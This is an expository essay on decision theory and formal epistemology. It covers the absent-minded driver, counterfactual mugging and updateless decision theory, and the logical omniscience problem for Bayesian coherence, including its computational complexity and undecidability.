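*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he must leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that he is absent-minded and that, when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell whether it is the first or the second.

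Since the exits look the same to him, he has to follow the same rule at both. If the rule is to leave the highway, he gets 0, and if it is to continue, he gets 1. He does better by leaving it partly to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. It is odd that chance helps, because when an agent cannot face the same observation twice in one run, some deterministic plan always does at least as well as any random one.

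Now he arrives at an exit. Under his plan he reaches the second exit on two-thirds of his trips and the first on all of them, so it seems reasonable to give credence 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose he reconsiders p for the rest of the journey. If he is at the first exit, a new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. The average is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

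which is highest at p = 1/3. The change appears to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he had adopted p = 1/3 in the bar, his trip would have been worth only 1. He has learned nothing on the road that he didn't expect to learn, since he was certain to reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed.

He could try to remove the conflict by finding a value of p that he wouldn't want to revise. The only such value is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, less than 4/3.

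The average goes wrong because it counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, once for each time the driver makes the same observation. Even the original plan therefore seems to be worth 1.6 on the road, when it was worth 4/3 in the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry discuss the same phenomenon in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), where probabilities change although no new information arrives. How often the driver reaches the second exit also depends on p. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Savage's states are supposed to be independent of the act, whereas "being at the second intersection" depends on what the driver does at the first.

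In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny any inconsistency. They argue that the driver at an exit decides only what to do there, and should hold his choice at the other exit fixed at whatever he planned. If he leaves the highway now, he gets 4 if this is the second exit, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he can expect (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2 from the rest of the trip, and if he continues from the second, he gets 1. The average from continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to change the plan.

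In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should treat a change of mind now as affecting only one exit. He will be in identical circumstances at the other exit, and whatever persuades him here should persuade him there too. They find both ways of reasoning plausible and neither universally valid, but they accept that the right rule is for him to commit himself to the plan he made in the bar.

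Holding the other choice fixed makes the best plan stable, but it isn't a reliable way to find that plan. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person forgets his own first move, and a poor pair of moves is also stable because changing either one alone doesn't help. In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver doesn't simply remember or recompute the plan from the bar at each exit and carry it out. That seems to be what the driver should do. He can still have credence 0.6 that he is at the first exit and use it to bet on where he is, but he doesn't need it to decide whether to exit.

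Logical omniscience doesn't protect him from this problem if he has really forgotten. It would protect another driver Piccione and Rubinstein mention, who perfectly remembers every intersection he has passed but can't work out from those memories that this is the seventeenth.

### Paying for a coin that landed tails

Unlike the driver, who learned nothing he could use, the agent in counterfactual mugging learns exactly what she would have wanted to know. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the case on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over $100 had the coin landed tails. If it landed tails, Omega asks her for the $100. She first hears about the arrangement when Omega tells her that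 the coin landed tails. She must decide whether to pay, knowing that she will never meet Omega again.

| Policy for tails | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy if you care only about money and value every extra dollar equally. After you condition on tails, heads has probability 0 and paying only costs you $100. The sum over observations no longer splits into separate terms, because the result under heads depends on what you would do under tails. The tails term contains only the $100 loss, even though your choice there also determines whether you get $10,000 under heads.

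According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent's earlier and later judgements differ in this case under both of the usual decision theories. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory by what it would indicate about the world. An agent following either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, but refuses when Omega appears.

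Updateless decision theory is the view that the agent should choose her policy from the prior and then keep to it. Wei Dai first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also in 2009. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. Before receiving any input, the agent considers every function from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(policy) = the sum, over all possible histories, of P(history, if the agent follows the policy) × u(history)

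An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest value. When an input arrives, she gives the output the policy assigns to it. Observations determine which part of the policy she carries out, but they never change the probabilities she uses to compare policies. An updateless cook breaks the egg into the bowl when it sinks, just as a Bayesian cook does. An updateless driver continues with probability 2/3 at both exits, and an updateless agent pays Omega.

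*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes UDT 1.0, in which the agent picks only the best response to the observation she has made, from UDT 1.1, in which she picks the whole policy first. Both versions use the prior. Picking the whole policy matters when the right response to one observation depends on her response to another, because it lets her coordinate the two.

### Should the agent stay with the prior?

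Nesov himself gives the case for refusing Omega. The coin has already landed tails, so you will never get the $10,000 and nothing good will come of paying. Defenders of updating can agree that committing earlier would have been wise. In Nesov's example, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. Someone who had signed it would pay Omega even after updating, because paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000. The disagreement is only about someone who never had the chance to sign.

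Wanting to be someone who pays, as one response recommends, is different from having a reason to pay. Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a case with two transparent boxes. A predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other. You can see what is in both, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking one. Still, nearly everyone who takes one box ends up with $1 million, and most people who take both end up with $1,000. Schwarz thinks the people who take one box are irrational and the situation happens to reward their irrationality.

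Updateless agents also depend heavily on the prior. A comment on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If q is the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, refusing is worth $10,000 × q and paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q), so paying is the better policy only if q is below about 0.33. An updateless agent who meets Omega must still use q to compare the policies, even though she can now see that No-mega isn't there. If her prior was badly wrong about such things, later evidence can't correct the comparison. A defender can say that a good prior would make No-mega very unlikely, but this relies heavily on credences formed before any evidence.

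However, Brown's argument and Greaves and Wallace's argument both support conditioning on the ground that it has the best expected results by the agent's prior credences, and by that standard paying Omega is worth $4,950. Someone who relies on these arguments but refuses to pay must explain why the standard doesn't apply here. She could answer that an agent should be guided by her present evidence, whatever she would have planned, and that the arguments only showed that planning and present evidence agree in ordinary cases. This position is consistent, but it assumes that present evidence should guide the agent, and the arguments from the prior no longer support that assumption.

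*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise that treats paying as something like cooperation with your past self, rather than as the result of a new theory of rational choice. On this view, updating gives you the right answer about what paying will achieve from now on, but you may still have a reason to do what your earlier self would have agreed to. That describes the conflict well, though it leaves open how strong the reason is when no agreement was ever made. LessWrong's entry on the problem notes that people are more willing to pay if they live in a world where Omega often makes such offers. But in that world an updating agent also has an ordinary reason to pay, if paying affects what Omega gives her next time, so people's greater willingness is weak evidence about a one-off offer.

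The argument for sticking to the plan is much stronger for the driver, who gained no information between the bar and the exit, than for someone who has learned how the coin landed. But in both cases the agent has to be able to compute the best policy in advance. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* therefore limits the clear use of updateless decision theory to a single agent without logical uncertainty, because several updateless agents would each have to commit before knowing the others' policies, and because thinking longer is itself a kind of updating for a reasoner who hasn't finished calculating.

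## Why does coherence require knowing all of logic?

The axioms of probability require an agent to give every logical truth credence 1, because a logical truth is true in every possible world. This applies to "it will rain or it won't", and equally to a sentence whose shortest proof is extremely long. An agent who hasn't worked out which sentences are logical truths is therefore likely to break the axioms, even though they don't mention proofs or theorems.

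The other requirements follow in a few lines. Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B can't both be true, and the addition rule gives

P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1

Replacing P(not-B) with 1 − P(B) gives P(A) ≤ P(B), so a sentence can't have a higher credence than one it entails. Logically equivalent sentences entail each other, so they must have the same credence.

A conclusion that follows from several premises can be false only if at least one premise is false. A coherent agent's credence that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the sum of its credences that each premise is false. An agent with credence 0.99 in each of twenty premises must have credence of at least 0.8 in anything that follows from them, and an agent who is certain of the premises must be certain of the conclusion.

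The requirement to know all of logic extends to mathematics. The axioms of arithmetic are not strictly logical truths, but anyone certain of them must also be certain of everything they entail. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

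The betting argument gives the same result. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that 8,633 is prime and pays $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is. Since 8,633 is 89 × 97, she loses $50 in every possible world. The bookmaker only has to know the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that knowing a logical fact the other person doesn't is enough to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense.

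Her credence of 0.5 is also accuracy-dominated, since its squared error is 0.25 in every world, while a credence of 0 would have no error in any. The agent with incoherent credences about rain, however, could find a better pair without knowing anything about the weather. This agent can tell that either 0 or 1 would be better than 0.5, but she has to determine whether the number is prime to find out which.

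### A bet on a digit of pi

Savage listed this requirement among the difficulties of his own theory in 1967. In the passage that Hacking quotes, a person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

Suppose the prize is $10 for naming the digit correctly, and the computation would take an afternoon that she values at $50. A guess is worth $1 on average, while computing the digit first would leave her $40 worse off, so she should guess. But the $1 average comes from giving each digit a credence of 1/10, and those credences are incoherent because coherence requires a credence of 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the other nine.

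Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't help her decide whether the computation is worth the effort either. Coherence requires her to be certain of the digit before she computes it, so computing it first has the same value as choosing now. The theory therefore places no value on the work a real person would have to do to find the answer.

Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking or would then lead to paradox. Hacking thought the problem was entirely general. He, and later Daniel Garber, proposed ways to relax the requirement that the agent know all of logic.

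*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent, Alexei, who meets the requirement in full. Alexei is playing a video game and may not know which game it is, but for any given deterministic game, he knows what every sequence of button presses will produce. If people were like Alexei, anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

### Truth tables

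We can start to see how much work coherence involves in propositional logic, which builds complex sentences from simple ones using "and", "or" and "not". Here a world is an assignment of true or false to each simple sentence, and a tautology is a sentence that is true under every assignment. We can always test for a tautology with a truth table, which has one row for each assignment. Three simple sentences need 8 rows, thirty need more than a billion, and a hundred need about 10³⁰.

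No one yet knows whether there is a much faster test, but complexity theory connects this question to many others. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Satisfiability, the problem of whether any assignment makes a given sentence true, is in NP because such an assignment is the certificate.

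A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is the typical example, according to *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010). Most computer scientists believe satisfiability has no fast general method, but no one has proved this.

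Testing for tautologies is the same problem in reverse, because a sentence is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Here the short certificate is for "no", and it is one row in which the sentence is false. Problems with short certificates for "no" form the class co-NP. Testing for tautologies is co-NP-complete, meaning it is in co-NP and every problem in co-NP can be translated quickly into it.

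Suppose an agent treats each simple sentence as the toss of a separate fair coin. Her credence in a complex sentence is then the proportion of rows in its truth table where it is true, so she gives credence 1 to exactly the tautologies. A computer that could work out her credences quickly could also solve every problem in co-NP quickly.

The difficulty comes from reserving certainty for what logic guarantees. In propositional logic, an agent who is certain that every simple sentence is false also has coherent credences, and a computer can quickly find her credence in any sentence by working through it once. She gives credence 1 to every tautology, but also to "it won't rain", and conditioning will never change her mind about the weather.

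### Checking whether credences fit together

Even an agent with only a few credences can't establish that they are coherent by checking them two at a time. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol will each vote for or against a proposal, and an agent has credence 0.8, for each pair of them, that the two will vote differently. Any two of these credences are coherent together, but all three are not. With only two ways to vote, at most two of the three pairs can disagree, so coherent credences would add up to at most 2, and these add up to 2.4. If the agent bought three tickets at $80 each, one for each pair, and each paid $100 if that pair disagreed, she would pay $240 and get back at most $200.

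*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies the general problem, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed. Given some sentences and a probability for each, the problem is to decide whether any distribution over the rows of the truth table produces those probabilities. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, this is equivalent to deciding whether the probabilities are coherent in the betting sense.

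Deciding whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as satisfiability because setting every probability to 1 turns it into the question of whether all the sentences can be true together, as *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) points out. It is also in NP because, in the geometry of the accuracy argument, coherent credences in K sentences are a weighted average of corners in K dimensions, and K + 1 corners are always enough. So although there may be 10³⁰ worlds, a list of at most K + 1 of them, with their weights, is enough to certify that the credences are coherent.

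Conditional credences probably make the problem harder. They are ratios of probabilities, so comparing them can involve multiplying probabilities together. According to *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), Mossé and colleagues have shown that checking constraints of this kind is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

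All these results concern the worst case. Working programs exist for checking coherence, and many sets of credences that a person might actually have are easy to check. But nobody has found a method that is fast for every set.

### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

A computer with enough time could fill in any truth table, but no computer can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it can be proved from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, however long it runs. These are a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, including the principle of mathematical induction. We assume the axioms are consistent and want coherent credences that give 1 to every theorem.

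A world is now a complete, consistent extension of the axioms. It contains every theorem and, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation, without contradiction. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) reports Haim Gaifman's 1964 result that coherent credences correspond to weighted mixtures of these worlds. The paper compares coherent credences to the beliefs of a reasoner who has thought forever, and notes that no computable assignment of credences is coherent.

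To prove this, suppose there were a program that took any sentence and any margin of error, and returned the coherent credence to within that margin. We could use it to pick out a single world:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order.
2. Take the next sentence, S, and let K be the conjunction of everything accepted so far. (At the start, K is any logical truth.) Estimate P(S given K) and P(not-S given K) more and more precisely, until one of them is definitely above 1/3.
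3. Accept that one and return to step 2.

Step 2 always ends. The two conditional credences add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, and an estimate accurate to within 0.05 will show that it is at least 0.4. A threshold of 1/2 wouldn't work, because if both credences were exactly 1/2, no estimate of finite precision could confirm that either was at least 1/2. We also never divide by zero, because each acceptance keeps more than a third of the credence in K, so after n sentences the credence in everything accepted is still above (1/3)ⁿ.

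The accepted sentences form a complete theory, since for every S the procedure accepts S or not-S. They include all the theorems, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0 and never gets above 1/3. They are also consistent. If they weren't, a contradiction would follow from the axioms and finitely many accepted sentences, and the conjunction of those sentences would have credence 0. We have just seen that its credence is not 0. The theory is also computable. To find out whether it contains the 500th sentence on the list, we run the procedure for 500 rounds.

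Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser proved that no such theory exists. Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory with enough arithmetic is incomplete if a program can list its axioms and the theory meets a condition somewhat stronger than consistency. In 1936 Rosser showed that consistency can replace this stronger condition. We need Rosser's version because our procedure guarantees only consistency and may accept false sentences. So the program we started with can't exist.

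Even approximate coherence is out of reach, because any program that returns an estimate for every sentence is wrong by at least 1/2 on some sentence. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "the program's estimate for G is below 1/2". If the estimate is below 1/2, we can prove G by writing out the program's calculation, so the coherent credence in G is 1. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the same calculation disproves G, so the coherent credence is 0. The error is at least 1/2 in both cases. A program that returns 1/2 for every sentence is never wrong by more than 1/2, so no program has a smaller worst-case error than that one.

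### True, provable, or computable in the limit

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic, a system for assigning probabilities to hypotheses, with a language rich enough for science and probabilities accessible enough to serve as the design for a learning machine. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how far these two conditions are compatible when the language includes arithmetic.

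They begin with a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It gives credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. It also includes Gaifman's condition, under which the credence in "some number has property F" is the limit of the credences in "0 or 1 or … or n has F" as n grows.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how strong Gaifman's condition is. A finite calculation settles the matter for each even number, so even an agent who only has to be certain of the theorems must have credence 1 or 0 in each case. If there is no counterexample, Gaifman's condition then makes her certain of the conjecture. If there is one, she is certain that the conjecture is false. Mercier and colleagues prove that the same happens with every sentence of arithmetic, so she has credence 1 in exactly the true ones. Alfred Tarski had shown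 that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no such formula can define these credences, and therefore no program can compute them.

Mercier and colleagues show that an inductive logician cannot drop Gaifman's condition and keep the rest of the framework if every model contains only the ordinary whole numbers, because the condition then follows from the other two axioms. They therefore replace truth with provability, so that only theorems must have credence 1.

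This helps, but the proof in the last section still rules out a computable assignment. Mercier and colleagues reach the same result by a similar route, following a path of sentences that always keeps a positive probability. However, some assignments are now computable in the limit. A program can go through the sentences and provisionally accept each one while searching for a refutation from the axioms and the sentences accepted earlier. If it finds one, it switches to the negation and revises later choices as needed. Its verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing.

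The resulting agent is certain about everything, so conditioning never changes her credences. Mercier and colleagues get credences between 0 and 1 by averaging several such assignments, each built on different empirical assumptions. Conditioning can change these credences, and they are still computable in the limit.

Nobody can tell when a verdict has settled. At any finite stage, the current estimate may be far too high or far too low. A program can't even produce lower bounds that rise towards each credence, since a lower bound for not-S gives an upper bound for S, and together they would make the credence computable. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they often know how fast their estimates converge. Mercier and colleagues consider credences of this kind useless to finite beings because they come with no such guarantee. That seems right if a procedure offers only convergence,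 but a procedure could also have good properties before its estimates converge.

Gaifman and Snir had proposed a different solution, counting a probability function as definable if we can define its values for elementary empirical sentences, such as "raven 1 is black and raven 2 is not". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic except the names of numbers, which removes the reason for adding arithmetic.

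### Leaving some sentences without a credence

Perhaps an agent doesn't need a credence in every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version of the requirement, which de Finetti and Jeffrey among others defended. It allows gaps in an agent's credences, provided she could fill them in coherently without changing any credence she already has. The argument for it is that coherence concerns how opinions fit together, so it shouldn't oblige anyone to have an opinion. De Finetti thought the betting argument supports only this version, since a person may have no disposition to bet on a proposition.

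If the theory requires only that the credences a person has be part of some complete coherent assignment, then someone who has never thought about the 87,653rd digit of pi doesn't violate it by failing to be certain of the digit. But if she does have a credence that the digit is 7, that credence must still be 0 or 1, and not 10%, because every coherent assignment gives that claim one of those two values.

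An agent's credences are no easier to check for coherence when she has no credence in some propositions. The person with opinions about the three voters had no credence in any logical truth, or in how Ann alone would vote, but her three credences were still incoherent. Likewise, if the shortest proof of D from A has a thousand intermediate steps, an agent with credence 0.9 in A and 0.6 in D is incoherent even if she has no credence in any of those steps.

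Imprecise credences have a similar problem. On the usual account, an imprecise credence represents a set of coherent assignments. Each of these gives every logical truth credence 1, so the range for a logical truth contains only 1. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014) proves that it is also NP-complete to decide whether constraints on the highest probabilities in such a set can be satisfied.

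For a mathematician the weaker requirement is still very strict. If she is certain of the Peano axioms, she can coherently have credence 0.5 in a sentence of arithmetic only if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. No program can list exactly these sentences. If one could, we could find out whether the axioms prove any given sentence by searching for a proof, a refutation or its appearance on the list, and no general method can do that. So she can't adopt a policy of having intermediate credences in exactly the sentences where coherence allows them.

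Having no credences about the digit would help Savage's bettor even less, because she has to name one. None of the ten possible guesses would have an expected utility, so the theory would give her no way to choose among them.

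## Is logical omniscience a harmless idealisation?

Nobody can be certain of every logical truth, and Bayesians have never claimed otherwise. Savage openly pretended that thinking takes his ideal person no time or effort. Physicists similarly pretend that slopes have no friction, and people praise virtues that no one fully has, so the fact that real reasoners fall short of the ideal doesn't refute the theory. Whether the idealisation is harmless depends on what it leaves out and what goes wrong as a result.

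### A slope without friction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Colin Howson, Michael Titelbaum and other philosophers defend Bayesian idealisations by comparing them to idealisations in physics. A physics course often begins with a block sliding down a perfectly smooth slope, although no such slope exists. The physicist then adds friction in stages and can give a reason for each addition. The series of models provides a kind of understanding that an accurate description alone would not. Bayesians have begun a similar series by allowing gaps and imprecision in credences, and by writing rules for agents who forget.

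The comparison holds only if the omission makes little difference, or if we know how to correct for it. A block slides down a frictionless 30-degree slope with an acceleration of 4.90 metres per second per second. If the coefficient of friction is 0.02, the true figure is 4.73, and halving the coefficient halves the error. The frictionless slope is therefore a good model of a slightly rough one, and we can use the full equation to calculate how far off it is.

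The model of a logically omniscient agent leaves out the thinking needed to work out an answer. In the omelet problem, that thinking is a few multiplications, which the cook can do quickly. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case where it is almost the whole problem. Professor Moriarty has given Watson a difficult logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach.

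Obviously Watson may look at the note. But the standard theory assigns the note no value, just as it assigned none to computing a digit of pi, so even the tiny effort of reading it makes looking the worse choice. This error is large, unlike the one on the slope, because the note may save Watson's life. The theory also has no measure of a problem's difficulty, so we can't use it to predict when the error will be small. Leaving Watson with no credence about the answer wouldn't help him, for the same reason it didn't help Savage's bettor.

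### What ought to be and what to do

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr distinguishes descriptive idealisations, which leave out complications, from normative ones, which describe a perfect standard. A physicist who models a slope as smooth is only leaving out friction, but many Bayesians think that credences ought to be coherent. If coherence is a perfect standard, the fact that everyone violates it doesn't refute it.

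David Christensen (2004) defends coherence in this way, by distinguishing what ought to be the case from what someone ought to do. There ought to be no wars, but if starting one would end all the others, perhaps we ought to start it. Similarly, a person's credences ought to be coherent, but she needn't remove an incoherence straight away if she hasn't noticed it. Declan Smithies (2015) likewise separates ordinary standards of rationality, which don't require logical omniscience, from ideal standards, which do.

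Carr argues that the ordinary and ideal standards rank beliefs in the same order and differ only in which circumstances they hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second holds fixed the time and her distance from the library. Likewise, the ordinary standard holds some of our cognitive limits fixed, and the ideal standard doesn't.

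Carr rejects the objection that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. She gives the example of somatoparaphrenia, a delusion in which a person believes that one of her own limbs belongs to somebody else. There is a clear sense in which the person can't believe otherwise, but her belief is still irrational. Carr also thinks the ideal standard has an advantage, because no choice of which limits to hold fixed is uniquely right. Carr can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, in the sense that her skeleton would allow it after a few years of stretching, but she would fall if she tried today. Similarly, whether a student can tell if 8,633 is prime depends on whether we allow her a second or an hour.

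If we ignore our limits, though, we need a reason for the ideal to stop at logic, since it would be better still to be certain of every truth, including whether it will rain. Carr replies that rationality may depend only on what is inside the mind, and that no version of the demand to be certain of every truth is acceptable. Suppose I am unsure of some truth. If I had to believe every actual truth, I would have to believe both that truth and that I am unsure of it. But once I believed that truth, it would be false that I am unsure of it.

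That is a good reason not to demand omniscience about everything, but it doesn't make the ideal useful. Everyone violates it, so by itself it doesn't distinguish a careful judge of evidence from a conspiracy theorist. Imitating it can also be a mistake. An ideally rational Watson would ignore the note and write down the answer, but the real Watson would probably die if he tried that. Calling omniscience an ideal answers the objection that the theory is too demanding, but Watson still needs a theory on which he should read the note.

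### Getting closer to coherence

The ideal could guide people if getting closer to it were always an improvement. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel (2018) argue that reducing incoherence is worthwhile even if we can't eliminate it, and Staffel (2019) developed ways to measure the distance between a person's credences and ideal ones. Such measures would also let us rank the careful judge above the conspiracy theorist, since the judge may be much closer to the ideal.

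The agent with credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain shows how this can work and how it can fail. The errors are squared errors, as before.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.1525 | 1.0525 |
| 0.7375 and 0.2875 | 0.15156 | 1.05156 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The nearest coherent pair is 0.725 and 0.275. If she moves only halfway to it, to 0.7375 and 0.2875, she is still incoherent, but her error is lower in both cases. Approximation works as well as it can here, because every step towards the coherent pair reduces her error whether or not it rains.

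But a person who notices that her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.05 may well keep the first at 0.75 and lower the second from 0.3 to 0.25, which makes them coherent. Her error then falls from 0.1525 to 0.125 if it rains, but rises from 1.0525 to 1.125 if it doesn't. So whether making her credences coherent is an improvement depends on the direction in which she moves them.

Her incoherence also makes it hard for her to settle whether this change is worth the risk. The change lowers her error on average only if the probability of rain is above 0.725. Her credence of 0.75 in rain favours the change, but her credence of 0.30 in no rain implies a probability of 0.70 for rain, which counts against it.

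It is also hard to say which ideal agent a person should compare herself with. Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* (2022) starts from the point that the ideal agent must have the same evidence as the person. If you know only that a coin is fair, your ideal counterpart has credence 0.5 in heads. If you have seen it land tails, a counterpart who hasn't seen the result is no guide to what you should think.

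Daoust then argues that some of your evidence is evidence your ideal counterpart can't have. His example is an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda. About 80% of participants judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which no coherent assignment of probabilities allows. Suppose you make this mistake, read the paper and recognise your own reasoning in it. You sensibly become less confident in your answers to such problems and start to rely on experts. Your ideal counterpart has never violated a requirement of rationality, so it can't know that it has. You therefore have no ideal counterpart with your evidence, and we can't measure how close you are to one.

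One response is to aim at accuracy instead, but then we are no longer defending the Bayesian ideal. Another is to apply the idea only to requirements that don't depend on evidence, such as the axioms of probability. We can see that 1.05 is more than 1 without an imaginary counterpart. Daoust finds this restriction too limiting, since conditioning and most other Bayesian requirements do depend on evidence. The restriction is reasonable if coherence is all we want to defend, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about logic.

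Suppose a student knows that one in twenty of the claims she thinks she has proved turns out to be false. For twenty such claims, coherence requires credence 1 in each of the nineteen theorems and credence 0 in the false claim, but she can't tell which is which. If she gives credence 1 to all twenty, her average squared error is 0.05. If she gives each 0.95, it is 0.0475. The second policy makes all twenty credences incoherent, but it is better for her. It relies on knowledge of her own mistakes that an ideal counterpart couldn't have.

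### A program that does the inference

Howson also suggested in 1992 that the early Bayesians were not mainly trying to describe people. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, a scientist with some hypotheses and data can write a computer program that simulates an ideal Bayesian and use it to draw the conclusion. Giving the program human weaknesses would defeat the purpose.

Suppose a coin has a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the three hypotheses start with equal credence. Someone tosses it ten times and gets seven heads. A program calculates the probability of the observed sequence under each hypothesis, rescales the results to sum to 1, and returns credences of about 0.02, 0.30 and 0.68. The only logical facts it needs are that the three hypotheses exclude one another and that each fixes the probability of every sequence. Logical omniscience about everything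 relevant to this problem is therefore achievable in a fraction of a second.

Here the idealisation is harmless, and a statistician can reasonably ask only whether the method does better than non-Bayesian methods. But before the program could start, a person had to choose the hypotheses and work out what each implied about the data. If she asks which straight line best fits points that lie on a parabola, the program will find that line, but further line-fitting will never suggest a curve. Working out what a complicated scientific theory implies may be the hardest part of the research. The defence therefore succeeds for problems that someone has already put into the right form, but it doesn't explain how a limited reasoner should put them in that form.

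### What is missing when someone misses a consequence?

Whether we can correct the theory depends partly on what goes wrong when a real person falls short of it. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, she never really fails to believe a necessary truth. He treats the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Every necessary truth is true in all possible worlds, so all necessary truths have the same content, and everyone believes it. A person may not know that a particular sentence expresses this content, but on his view that is ignorance about words.

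A person can be sure of a fact stated one way and unsure of the same fact stated another way. In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Wolfgang Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

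But ignorance about words can't be the whole explanation, as Stalnaker recognised. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, which is also a fact about words. If she knew everything that followed from what she knew about words, she would recognise every theorem, but she doesn't.

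Stalnaker therefore added the idea, which David Lewis (1982) also defended, that a mind can be in fragments. Lewis reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On the fragmentation account, someone like this has several bodies of belief, each consistent, and uses different ones in different circumstances. He misses the contradiction because he never puts these bodies of belief together.

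Elga and Rayo turn this into a decision theory. They imagine two people trying to complete an English word whose last two letters are MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one solves the puzzle. The other can use this knowledge to write an essay, or to answer the question "Does 'dreamt' end in MT?", but not to solve the puzzle. They represent her with a table in which each row gives coherent probabilities for one kind of situation. She maximises expected utility using whichever row applies.

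Elga and Rayo want the agent to get the easy cases right. Watson, for example, shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But a single set of credences, even an incoherent one, can't respect all the obvious entailments without also respecting many that are not obvious. If A obviously entails B, and B obviously entails C, then respecting both steps means that P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C), so the credences also respect the entailment from A to C. The same holds for a long proof, which is a chain of obvious steps.

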